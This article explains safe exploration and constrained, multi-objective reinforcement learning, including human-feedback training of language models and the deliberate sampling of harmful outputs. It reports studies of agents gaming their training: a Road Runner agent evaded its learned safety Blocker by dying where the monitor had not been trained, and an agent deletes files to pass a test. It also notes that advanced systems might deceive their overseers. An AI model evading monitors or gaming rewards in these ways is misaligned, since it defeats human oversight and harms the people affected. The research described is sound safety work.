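# Safe exploration and unsafe sampling when AI systems are trained on several objectives

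## What safe exploration means when training has several objectives

Safe exploration means letting a system learn by trial and error without causing unacceptable harm. The problem arises in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical score for the outcome, and adjusts itself to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers use this method to train robots, game-playing programs and chatbots. The program has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and some of them will be bad. The problem is harder when designers have several objectives, typically good performance and safety, because an action can do well on one objective and be harmful on another.

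A robot that learns to deliver coffee, an example from the textbook section *Social Impact*, is enough to introduce the vocabulary. What the robot senses, such as its position and the people nearby, makes up the state, and its movements are the actions. The rule that turns a state into an action is the policy, nowadays usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. One complete attempt at a delivery is a rollout. The designer supplies a reward, say ten points for a cup that arrives and a small deduction for every second it takes. Training then goes round a loop. The robot runs its current policy for a batch of rollouts, the algorithm works out which actions led to more reward than expected, and it changes the network so that those actions become more probable. The loop pushes up the expected return,

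J_r(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E means the average over many rollouts, and γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

To learn, the robot must sometimes explore, which means trying actions with uncertain results instead of the one that currently looks best. *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes the most basic method, called ε-greedy. With probability 1−ε the agent takes the action that looks best, and otherwise it picks one at random. At ε = 0.1, a delivery of 200 steps contains about 20 random movements. The best way to deliver coffee may be safe, but a robot that is still exploring might hit someone or throw the cup, and it receives the negative reward only afterwards.

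In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) list safe exploration as one of five research problems about accidents. The others are side effects, reward hacking (scoring well in a way the designer did not intend), costly human oversight, and conditions that change after training. In their example, a cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping but never try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. They note that common exploration rules such as ε-greedy make no attempt to avoid dangerous actions, and that an explorer following a coherent bad plan could do more damage than one acting at random. Engineers often rely on a hard-coded override, such as one that makes a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance.

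### What can be unsafe

It helps to measure harm separately from reward, using a number called the cost. For the coffee robot, the cost might be 1 at every step in which it touches a person and 0 otherwise. States, actions, rollouts and policies can each be unsafe. An example of an unsafe state is the robot standing with two wheels over the edge of a staircase. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an unsafe action, in which a robot arm exceeds its motors' torque limit. Doing so even once can ruin the hardware. A rollout is unsafe if its total cost is too high, and a policy is unsafe if its average cost over many rollouts exceeds a stated cost limit.

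The same behaviour can be safe at one of these levels and unsafe at another. Suppose the limit is an average cost of 25 per rollout. A policy with rollout costs of 0, 0, 0 and 100 meets it exactly, even though the fourth rollout endangered anyone nearby. Anyone who calls a system safe therefore has to state both the limit and the level at which it applies.

One older proposal defines safety by reversibility rather than by costs, and counts an agent as safe if it can always get back to where it was. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei accept this as a rule of thumb for some robots but reject it as a general definition, because it forbids good irreversible actions as well as bad ones.

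Unsafe sampling means drawing actions or outputs during training that break the safety requirement, whatever level the requirement applies to. It is usually an accidental by-product of exploration, but developers also do it on purpose, for example to collect harmful outputs for training a detector.

### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard mathematical model is older than the worry about AI accidents. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, studied a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, and sought a controller that minimises one cost while the others stay under fixed limits. A Markov decision process is the usual description of a reinforcement learning problem: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a reward. The constrained version adds a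 cost c at each step and a limit d. Writing J_c(π) for the expected total cost of a policy, computed just as J_r(π) is from rewards, the problem becomes:

maximise J_r(π) over all policies π, subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

With several kinds of harm there are several costs, each with its own limit. The policies that meet every limit form the feasible set.

Altman also established that the best policy may have to choose at random. Suppose the coffee robot can take a short route through a crowded corridor, with a reward of 10 and an expected cost of 4, or a long route with a reward of 6 and no cost. If the limit on expected cost is 1, a robot that always takes the same route must take the long one and earns 6. The optimal policy takes the risky corridor at random a quarter of the time, which brings the expected cost to exactly 1 and raises the expected reward to 7. Limiting the average cost suits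 some harms but not others. A stricter formulation requires the cost to stay under the limit at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues describe it as hard to learn under, so engineers often enforce it with an outside filter on the actions.

Altman's methods assumed that the workings of the environment were known. Combining constraints with learning by trial and error became a research programme of its own with OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a collection of simulated robot tasks with separate reward and cost signals. In the accompanying paper, Ray and colleagues proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to state safe exploration problems, in preference to adding a fixed-weight penalty for harm to the reward. They considered the objection that somebody still has to write the cost function, so a badly written one merely moves the problem of specifying what people want. They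 replied that costs, like rewards, can come from human judgements. They also conjectured that a cost such as "do not strike a human" would carry over from task to task, while a reward for assembling one particular widget would not. The objection still applies to any hazard that the cost leaves out.

### Several objectives at once

A limit on harm doesn't determine how to trade speed against battery life. To compare such trade-offs, researchers use Pareto optimality, a concept from economics. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy improves on it in one objective without doing worse in another, and the outcomes of all such policies form the Pareto front. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safe Pareto front in the same way, but compares only policies that meet the cost limits. The paper warns that removing the unsafe policies from the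 ordinary front does not in general produce the safe one. Invented scores for four coffee-robot policies, with a cost limit of 1, show why.

| Policy | Speed | Battery saving | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 |

If these four policies are the only choices, A beats the rest on both objectives and is the whole ordinary Pareto front. Removing A as unsafe leaves that front empty. B and C are both within the limit and neither beats the other, so they form the safe Pareto front. A developer who trains without limits and discards unsafe results at the end could run A during training and still miss both B and C. Policy D does poorly on both objectives, but it is strictly safe, which means that its cost is below the limit with some margin. Strictly safe policies matter because a cautious learner can start from one.

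### Safe at the end, or safe throughout

Nothing in the constrained problem refers to the policies that training runs on the way to its answer. Ray and colleagues say as much: the model describes which policies are acceptable and does not, by itself, provide a way to explore acceptably. The stronger requirement needs its own formula. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, write it as

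J_c(πₙ) ≤ d for every n = 1, …, N,

where πₙ is the policy that runs in the n-th of N training rollouts. Low reward along the way is tolerable under this rule, and excess cost is not. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, treat exactly this as the dividing line between safe exploration and safe reinforcement learning in general.

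A method can produce a safe final policy and still be unsafe during training. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated robots, compared four constrained methods over 500 million training steps each, under a safety limit of 25 per rollout. In one task, a humanoid had to run forward without exceeding a speed threshold. All four methods finished within the limit, but three of them had broken it during training. For one of these, P3O, the excess above the limit, averaged over the whole run, was larger than the limit itself.

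In two of the benchmark's navigation tasks, all four algorithms noticeably exceeded the limit. Tomilin and colleagues attribute this to the agent having to discover which behaviours are unsafe before it can avoid them. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) describes a learner with no constraint that ended up with compliant plans, but only after a phase in which about two thirds of its training missions in the scenario were violations. A second learner had to stop exploring a scenario for about 20 missions after each violation. In two training runs on one scenario, it committed its aircraft in only 58 and 64 of 1,200 missions, and 55 and 54 of those were violations, so it never collected the compliant trials it needed. In another run under the same restriction, it happened to find a compliant plan early and then committed its aircraft in 397 of 400 later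 missions without a violation. The restriction kept the number of violations down, but whether the learner gained anything useful from its remaining missions depended partly on luck.

Prior knowledge can help a learner avoid this problem. Yang and colleagues consider safe exploration almost impossible for an agent that knows nothing about its environment, since it could only discover dangers by trial and error. Li and colleagues similarly note that the existence of a strictly safe policy does not help a learner that doesn't know which policy it is. They suggest that a known safe policy is often available in practice, such as a conservative rule-based controller for a self-driving car.

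### Training a language model from human feedback

The same terms apply to language models. The prompt is the initial state, each word or word fragment the model adds is an action, and the finished answer is a rollout. The model explores without a special rule because it draws each word at random from its own probabilities, and so gives different answers to the same prompt.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually begins with a model that has already learned to predict text, which developers then train further on examples of good answers. The result is the starting model, π₀. It writes two or more answers to each of many prompts, and people mark which they prefer. On these judgements the developers train a reward model, a network that gives a score r(x, y) to an answer y to a prompt x. The usual training rule ties scores to choices: it sets the probability that people prefer y₁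 to y₂ at 1/(1 + e^−Δ), where Δ is the score of y₁ minus the score of y₂. A lead of one point then corresponds to a preference about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning finally adjusts the policy π, which starts out as a copy of π₀, to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ).

The second term penalizes the policy for drifting from the starting model. With β at 0.1, an answer that the policy has made a thousand times more likely than it was under π₀ loses about 0.7 points. Developers include the penalty because the reward model was trained on only a limited range of text. Far outside that range, training tends to find bad answers that score well.

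The penalty narrows exploration but does not limit harm. If the starting model sometimes explains how to make a poison, the policy can keep doing so at the same rate without being penalised. To control harm separately, a developer can train a cost model that scores harmfulness, just as the reward model scores quality. The developer can then apply the constrained problem to text by maximising the expected reward while keeping the expected harm at or below d.

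### Damage done by a sample, and habits learned from it

How much unsafe sampling matters depends on where it happens. Yang and colleagues distinguish training in a simulator, where a crash hurts nobody and they consider safe exploration unnecessary, from learning while acting in the real world. In *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note that a real robot's failed attempt may damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue. A language-model agent with internet access is in a similar position, because if it sends an email or deletes a file during a rollout, the action can't be undone, however the final policy behaves.

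Most chatbot training resembles the simulator. A model in a closed run can write instructions for a poison without harming anyone if only the reward model processes them. Unsafe samples can still cause problems because the model learns from them. *MC-CPO* (2026), a study of automated tutoring, included an action that earned high engagement but broke the teaching constraints. Unconstrained training reinforced that action until the policy chose it almost every time, with a return of 0.999 and a violation in nearly every episode. The study also tested a filter that blocked violations only at evaluation. This left training unchanged, so the underlying policy still learned to favour the action. A constrained method reduced the policy's use of the action towards zero and settled at a return of 0.600, about the theoretical value for a safe policy in that environment.

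When a model generates text in a closed training run, the effect of an unsafe sample depends largely on its score. If the reward model gives a harmful answer a low score, the update makes such answers rarer, so the sample was useful. If it gives the answer a high score, the update makes such answers more likely. An agent that deletes a stranger's files to pass a test does harm both immediately and through training, because the files are gone before any score arrives and the passing score then trains the agent to delete files again.

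## Writing safety as a weight, a limit or a gate

A developer who has a reward for performance and a cost for harm still has to decide which combination of the two counts as best. Suppose the coffee robot has three policies. Policy A avoids the crowded corridor, B goes through it slowly, and C rushes through.

| Policy | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 2 |
| C | 10 | 4 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that every rollout of a policy has exactly the reward and cost in the table. More reward always comes with more cost here, so all three policies are Pareto optimal if the developer must pick just one.

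### Weights and limits

The simplest rule is a weighted sum, r − λc, in which the weight λ is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of harm. A scores 2 at any weight, B scores 5 − 2λ, and C scores 10 − 4λ. C scores highest when λ is below 2, and A scores highest when it is above 2. At exactly 2, A and C tie on 2 points while B has 1. No value of λ makes B the best, although B is the obvious choice for someone who can accept 2 units of harm but not 4.

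A graph with cost on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical axis shows why. Points with the same weighted score lie on a straight line of slope λ, and the best policy is the last one the line touches as it moves upwards. The line from A to C passes through a reward of 6 at a cost of 2, so B sits one point below it, where the Pareto front curves inwards. Weighted sums reach only the convex part of the front, which bulges outwards. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalar reward is not enough* that no linear weighting favours a solution in a concave region, even though it is an optimal trade-off.

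Under a cost limit, where the rule is to maximise reward with a cost of at most 2, C drops out and B beats A. But this holds only if the developer must choose one fixed policy. If the robot can toss a coin before each rollout and run A on heads and C on tails, it earns 6 on average at an average cost of 2, which meets the limit and beats B. Running C with probability p and A otherwise gives an average reward of 2 + 8p and an average cost of 4p, so varying p traces the whole straight line from A to C and fills the dent in the front. *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) notes that the front is always convex when randomised policies are allowed, but may have concave regions when policies must be deterministic, meaning that they never choose at random.

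Half of the mixture's rollouts still have a cost of 4, which is a serious problem if the cost counts collisions. Röpke and colleagues observe that developers often prefer deterministic policies in safety-critical work, partly because a randomised policy can look better on average and still have catastrophic outcomes.

Applying the limit at each step doesn't necessarily rule out the mixture. The stepwise limits that Li and colleagues study restrict the expected cost at a given step, so if C incurred its whole cost at one step, the mixture would still average 2 there. Ruling out the mixture takes a requirement on every rollout.

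### When a limit and a weight are equivalent

The constrained problem has a close link to the weighted sum through a formula called the Lagrangian, where d is the cost limit:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ( J_c(π) − d ).

For a fixed λ, the term λd is a constant, so the policy with the highest L also has the highest weighted sum. A policy within the limit has an L at least as high as its reward, because the bracket is zero or negative. The highest L over all policies is therefore an upper bound on the best reward attainable within the limit. The dual problem is to find the λ that gives the lowest bound. If that bound equals the best reward within the limit, strong duality holds. Otherwise, the difference between them is the duality gap.

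With a limit of 2, L is 2 + 2λ for A, 5 for B and 10 − 2λ for C. The bound is the largest of these three values, which is 8 at λ = 1, 6 at λ = 2 (its minimum) and 8 at λ = 3. Without mixtures, the best reward within the limit is B's 5, which leaves a gap of 1. With mixtures, the best reward is 6, so there is no gap.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that this holds generally if rewards and costs are bounded, a strictly safe policy exists (A in the example) and the developer may use any randomised policy. The problem is not convex in the policy, so the proof works with how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. For any two policies, some third policy has exactly the average of their visit frequencies, and reward and cost are both linear in those frequencies. The best reward is therefore a concave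 function of the cost limit, so each extra unit of permitted cost adds at most as much reward as the one before. In the example, the best reward is 2 + 2d for limits d up to 4. The matching weight is the slope, 2, which means that one more unit of permitted cost adds two units of reward.

Weights and limits therefore trace the same Pareto front, but Paternain and colleagues warn that the relation between them is not trivial and that a limit is often much simpler to specify. In the example, every limit between 0 and 4 corresponds to the same weight, and raising λ from 1.9 to 2.1 changes the result from C to A.

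The equivalence weakens outside the ideal setting. For neural networks, the theorem bounds the gap by a quantity proportional to the network's approximation error divided by 1 − γ, which multiplies the error by 100 when γ is 0.99. According to the paper, many networks in use also can't represent every randomised policy, because they output only the mean of an action and sometimes its variance. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives another exception, a small problem in which a transition probability is known only to lie between two bounds and the limit must hold in the worst case. The gap is zero if the two bounds coincide, but not in general.

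Even with no gap, knowing the right weight may not identify the right policy. At λ = 2, the even mixture ties with A, with every other mixture of A and C, and with C alone, which reaches twice the limit. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that must spend at least a third of its time at each of two lookout points and as much of the rest as possible at its base. Choosing at random between the two permitted moves at every step solves the problem. If the robot maximises a weighted sum of time at the three places, it either returns to base as often as it can or stays at one lookout permanently, unless all three places have equal weights, in which case every policy ties.

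Duality does not make training safe either, because neither the theorem nor the constrained problem restricts the policies run during training. The matching weight depends on how the environment behaves, which the learner does not know at the start. Paternain and colleagues tested their algorithm on a grid with two bridges, where the shorter bridge was unsafe and the agent had to avoid it with 99% probability. The agent ended up using the safe bridge, but the algorithm starts at λ = 0, where the best policy is to take the shortest path, over the unsafe bridge.

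Methods that adjust λ automatically can also oscillate around the matching weight. In the three-policy example, that would mean running C, then A, then C again, with an average cost of 2 over training. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that, in general, stopping such a process does not yield a nearly optimal policy. They propose continuing to adjust the weight after training, so that it tracks how far the agent has fallen behind on each requirement, and prove that the long-run averages then meet the requirements. This suits a robot that must spend some of its time at a lookout point, but a robot that alternates between harmless and harmful rollouts could also meet its requirements on average.

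### Strict priority for safety

A developer who thinks that no amount of coffee justifies any extra risk of injury can use strict priority, which compares policies on cost first and uses reward only to break ties. This is also called a lexicographic order, because dictionaries order words in the same way. In the example, strict priority picks A, and would still pick A if C's reward were a million.

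*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states the idea as an axiom called Safety First. If two gambles p and q have only safe outcomes, adding any probability of disaster to p, however small, makes it worse than q, however good p was. No single numerical score can express this. If p starts out better than q, ranking the gambles by expected score would always give a break-even probability of disaster, at which the two are equally good. Under the axiom there is no such probability, because p is better than q with no chance of disaster and worse with any chance at all.

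If A, B and C are the only options, a weighted sum with any λ above 2 also selects A. The results can differ when risks can be very small. At λ = 10, a policy with a reward of 3 and a cost of 0.01 scores 2.9 and beats A. Raising λ to 200 selects A again, but a policy with the same reward and a cost of 0.0001 would still beat it.

Taken literally, strict priority may keep a robot in its dock, since almost every movement carries some risk. It also lets tiny errors in the estimated cost override large differences in reward. Shakerinava and colleagues mention an earlier method that relaxes the rule by giving each objective some slack. If the developer treats costs up to 2 above the minimum as equally safe, strict priority becomes a cost limit, and it selects B because B ties with A on safety and has a higher reward.

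### Gates and products

A gate gives the reward only if a rollout or output passes a safety test. Suppose a rollout gets no reward when its cost is above 2. Then A scores 2, B scores 5 and C scores 0, so B scores highest. The coin-tossing mixture averages 1, because its C rollouts get no reward. A gate on each rollout can therefore select a policy that no weighted sum selects, and it does not let harmless rollouts make up for harmful ones. Language model developers also use gates to deny reward to harmful answers.

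A product reduces the reward as the danger rises. With the score r(1 − 0.2c), A gets 2, B gets 3 and C gets 2. B scores highest for any coefficient of c between about 0.17 and 0.3.

A gate gives the same zero reward to a rollout with a cost of 2.1 and one with a cost of 40, so if most early rollouts fail, the learner can't tell which of them were less dangerous. If safe rollouts can have negative rewards, a rollout that fails the test can also get a higher reward than one that passes. Negative rewards cause a similar problem in a product, where multiplying a reward of −1 by a safety factor of 0.2 raises it to −0.2, so a more dangerous rollout would score higher.

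Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran (2024), in *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, combine a product with a gate and deal with both problems. A separate network estimates Q, the discounted probability that an action will lead to failure. The method multiplies positive rewards by 1 − λQ and negative rewards by λQ. If the next state is not safe, it replaces the reward with a fixed penalty −K, where

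K > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards per step, and H is the largest number of steps between a failure becoming unavoidable and happening. Under this condition, receiving the highest reward for H steps and then the penalty forever is worse than staying safe and receiving the lowest reward forever. With rewards between −1 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, K must be above about 1.21.

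In seven simulated robot tasks, the method had considerably fewer violations than six alternatives, with higher or competitive returns. Honari and colleagues see not having to tune a cost limit as an advantage, though somebody still has to choose how aggressive the policy should be, which sets λ. Their safety guarantee applies to the policy after training has converged, and it assumes that whether a state counts as a violation doesn't depend on chance. During training the agent still enters unsafe states, and the method stores these experiences separately.

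### Scoring by the largest shortfall

Tchebycheff scoring, which some papers spell Chebyshev, starts from the best value attainable on each objective separately. In the example these are a reward of 10 and a cost of 0. The rule weights each policy's shortfall from these values and looks only at the largest:

minimise max{ w_r(10 − J_r), w_c J_c }.

With w_r = 1 and w_c = 2, A scores 8 because of its low reward and C scores 8 because of its cost, while B has the lowest score, 5. Keeping w_r at 1, B is the best of the three fixed policies for any w_c between 1.25 and 4. If mixtures are allowed, the even mixture of A and C is the only best choice at w_c = 2, with a score of 4.

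Scoring a policy only by its largest shortfall can hide differences in the other objectives. A policy with a reward of 5 and a cost of 2.4 would also score 5, although B is plainly better. Röpke and colleagues use an augmented version, which adds a small multiple of the total shortfall to break such ties. A smooth version replaces the maximum with a formula that is easier to optimise.

The rules give different answers for the same policies:

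| Rule | A | B | C | Even mixture of A and C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, λ = 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 | C |
| Weighted sum, λ = 3 | 2 | −1 | −2 | 0 | A |
| Average cost at most 2 | 2 | 5 | excluded | 6 | Mixture |
| Strict priority (compares cost first) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | A |
| Gate on each rollout | 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | B |
| Product, r(1 − 0.2c) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | B |
| Tchebycheff, w_r = 1, w_c = 2 (lower is better) | 8 | 5 | 8 | 4 | Mixture |

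Tchebycheff scoring does not by itself enforce a limit. If w_c falls to 1, C is the best of the three fixed policies, with a score of 4. The best mixture then runs C two thirds of the time, at an average cost of about 2.7, which is also above a limit of 2. Li and colleagues point out that when safety is one more objective in the trade-off, whether the result is safe depends on the chosen preferences. They keep cost limits separate and use Tchebycheff scoring only to balance the performance objectives. They also measure shortfalls from the best values that safe policies can reach, which in the example with a limit of 2 would be a reward of 6 rather than 10.

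### Whether one scalar reward is enough

Most reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a scalar reward, which is a single number. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that maximising such a reward could account for intelligence and all its associated abilities. One of their examples is AlphaZero, which received only +1 for winning a board game and −1 for losing, yet learned to balance attack against defence and influence against territory. They write that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives as well as attitudes to risk. They regard multi-objective learning as a specialised problem whose solutions usually don't generalise.

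In a direct reply, Vamplew and colleagues accept that a scalar reward is enough for some abilities, such as imitation, but object that it can't represent strict priority between objectives and that linear weights miss the concave parts of a Pareto front. They also argue that vector rewards, not scalar ones, are the more general case, because a scalar is a vector with one entry. A method that handles several rewards can therefore handle one, but a method that handles one may not handle several.

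Vamplew and colleagues' practical arguments bear more directly on safety. When priorities change, a learner that keeps separate estimates for travel time, energy use and harm can switch to a new trade-off almost immediately, while one that has only seen their total has to learn again. After an accident, separate estimates also let people check which trade-off the system made and what the alternatives would have been. The engineers who set the weights are usually neither ethicists nor legal experts, so others need to be able to see and change the trade-off. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that none of this guarantees control over a system with superhuman abilities, which might deceive its overseers.

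The two papers partly address different questions. Silver and colleagues claim that abilities arise from maximising some reward. They distinguish this from the older reward hypothesis, that every goal can be written as a reward. A single reward might produce an intelligent system and still be a poor way to specify a safe one. The reward hypothesis matters more for safety requirements, and in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly when it holds. A reward computed from only the latest step can capture preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms: four standard ones for choices between gambles, and one about how preferences carry over from one step to the next.

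Strict priority violates continuity, one of the standard axioms, because it has no break-even probability. A limit on average cost violates another, independence, which requires that mixing the same third option into two alternatives never reverses the preference between them. If average cost is limited to 2, A is preferable to C because C breaks the limit. But when each is mixed half and half with A, the first mixture is still A, with a reward of 2, while the second earns 6 within the limit. The preference has reversed, so no scalar reward can reproduce the ranking.

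A gate on each rollout satisfies both axioms, because it assigns a number to every rollout. The reward has to depend on the cost so far, not just on the latest step, so the agent needs a running total of the cost among its observations. A scalar reward can therefore select B, although a fixed linear weight can't, which answers part of the objection about concave fronts. No single fixed reward can express a limit on average cost. Constrained training methods get around this by measuring reward and cost separately, so that the weight used to combine them into one number can change between updates.

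## Getting a safety signal, and when to sample unsafe behaviour on purpose

Weights, limits and gates all depend on a measure of harm, which the learner has to obtain. If the coffee robot has never been near a staircase, it has no experience that distinguishes the top step from any other patch of floor. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) call the dependence on trial and error the fundamental problem for a learner without prior knowledge.

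### Written costs and human overseers

The simplest signal is a cost that an engineer writes as code, such as the coffee robot's cost for touching a person. This works if a sensor can detect the harm. Saunders and colleagues argue that it doesn't scale to complex settings, where accidents take many different forms.

A written penalty also gives the learner no signal until the learner incurs it. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, measured how many failures this can involve in a simulated arena where an agent collected apples and could fall off the edge. A standard learner received 1 point per apple and lost 1 per fall. Even in the best case, it fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay on. Raising the penalty to 5 or 10 points prevented training from converging.

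Saunders and colleagues instead put a person between the agent and its environment. At each step, the person sees the state and the agent's proposed action. If the action would be catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one and the agent receives a penalty, so it can learn to avoid the action without taking it. The researchers use the person's decisions as labelled examples to train a classifier, the Blocker, which takes over once it imitates the person well enough. Because a missed catastrophe is worse than a needless block, they start with a Blocker that stops too many actions and relax it only until the agent can learn the task.

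They tested the scheme on three Atari video games, with a person overseeing the first four and a half hours and the Blocker overseeing the next 12 to 24. In Pong, the agent had to keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it had to avoid shooting its own barriers. It learned to play both games well without a catastrophe, while an agent with no oversight had more than 10,000 in each. In Road Runner, where the agent had to avoid dying on the first level, the scheme cut deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but did not eliminate them. The researchers chose only catastrophes that an overseer could avert at the last moment. Some mistakes become irreversible hundreds of frames before the harm, and preventing those takes much more understanding of the game.

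A learned safety signal has to remain reliable even when the policy can gain reward from its errors. An early version of the Road Runner Blocker failed to do this. Dying at the right moment lets the player repeat part of the first level, which earns more points than the harder second level. The Blocker stopped the usual form of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait to be killed in the top right corner of the screen, which looked unlike the Blocker's training examples. Deaths rose almost to the level of an agent without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels and retrained the Blocker, which reduced the average death rate by a factor of 20.

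The Blocker also has to stay on permanently. A comparison agent that received large penalties but no blocks never stopped causing catastrophes. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. This is probably because the agent forgets. Once it stops making the mistake, its recent experience no longer contains the penalty, and later updates can overwrite what it learned. When the researchers stopped updating the network, attempted catastrophes fell from 0.012 to 0.003 per game.

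The same shortage of bad examples makes human oversight expensive. Saunders and colleagues estimate the labelling time as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples from such an agent would take about 110 days. One of the paper's suggested remedies is to start with agents that seek out catastrophes, so that the overseer sees many attempts early.

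Work on robots still relies heavily on people. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes one method that gives a negative reward at the moment a person takes over, so the person's correction need not be close to optimal. In most such systems, an operator has to watch the robot and decide when to step in. *UniIntervene++* gives those decisions to a second learned agent and keeps human takeover as a fallback.

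### Labels on imagined behaviour

People can also label behaviour that never took place. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) first train a model that predicts how the environment responds to actions. Their method, ReQueST, uses this model to generate imagined rollouts, and a user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. An ensemble of neural networks learns to predict these labels and serves as the reward model. The cycle repeats until the user is satisfied. An agent acts in the environment only after that, using both models to plan.

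Imagining rollouts at random would waste the user's time, so ReQueST searches for four kinds:

- rollouts on which the networks disagree most
- rollouts with the highest predicted reward, which expose bad behaviour that the reward model overrates
- rollouts with the lowest predicted reward, which supply unsafe examples
- rollouts that differ most from those already labelled.

For each kind, it looks for the rollout τ that maximises

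U(τ) + w log p(τ),

where U measures how well τ fits the description, p is its probability under the environment model, and w sets how realistic it has to be.

One test used a flat map with a goal in the lower left and a trap in the upper right. Training rollouts started near the goal, but the finished agent started near the trap. Two comparison methods collected labels only on rollouts from the training environment, which rarely came near the trap. Their reward models detected none of the unsafe states, and the resulting agents entered the trap 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model detected all the unsafe states, although the agent had visited none of them while learning the reward, and the finished agent never entered the trap.

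The test conditions favoured the method. A program that knew the right answers stood in for the user. Each state was a position on the map, so with w at zero the method could ask about any point without finding a route to it. The researchers designed the task so that this setting should work best, but in a car-racing game, where the states were images, the most realistic rollouts gave the best results. The environment model also came from random exploration, which could itself be unsafe. Reddy and colleagues reply that one environment model can serve many tasks, and that safe demonstrations could replace the random data.

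Rahtz and colleagues tried this with human contractors in their arena. The contractors spent 160 hours exploring it while trying to stay away from the edge, and 10 hours drawing reward curves for imagined video clips, with negative values close to the edge. Training this agent involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training the standard learner, and all of this agent's falls were contractors' mistakes. However, the agent collected only two of the three apples on average, while the standard learner collected all three.

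The researchers then deleted every rollout that contained a fall and repeated the whole process with new labels. The resulting agent was about as safe, even though its data contained no falls, so labels on states near the edge were enough for it to learn where the danger began. Some hazards have no such borderline states. Rahtz and colleagues mention a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, which becomes unsafe the instant the gripper opens. They suggest training the environment model on plastic cups and hoping that it generalises. The method also fails if people can't recognise the unsafe state when they see it.

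### Sampling bad outputs from language models

In a closed training run, developers can let a language model produce real unsafe samples instead of imagined ones, but a model with some safety training rarely produces them.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five such models. When each model answered each request once, always choosing the most probable next word, 0.3% to 16.6% of the requests got a harmful answer, depending on the model. When they drew 10,000 random answers per request, 17.9% to 99.5% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 1.6% to 74%. An automatic judge scored the answers, and with so many answers per request, even a small error rate in the judge would inflate these shares.

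Reinforcement learning rarely samples harmful answers that the model is unlikely to give. If a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and training draws five answers to the prompt at a time, it appears in about one batch in 2,000. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that an ordinary update directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only when the model has sampled it. Otherwise, the probability falls only indirectly, because other answers become more likely or because the model generalises from similar answers. Direct corrections therefore become rarer as the model improves.

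Their method, RePULSe, adds a second sampling distribution that favours bad answers:

σ(y|x) ∝ π(y|x) e^(−k r(x, y)).

Here π is again the policy and r the reward, and k sets how strongly the distribution favours low rewards. The symbol ∝ means the values are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the harmful answer above has a reward of −5 and all other answers have a reward of 0. Setting k = 2 multiplies the harmful answer's weight by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and raises its probability from 0.01% to about 69%. Keeping π in the formula directs the search to bad answers that the policy might plausibly give.

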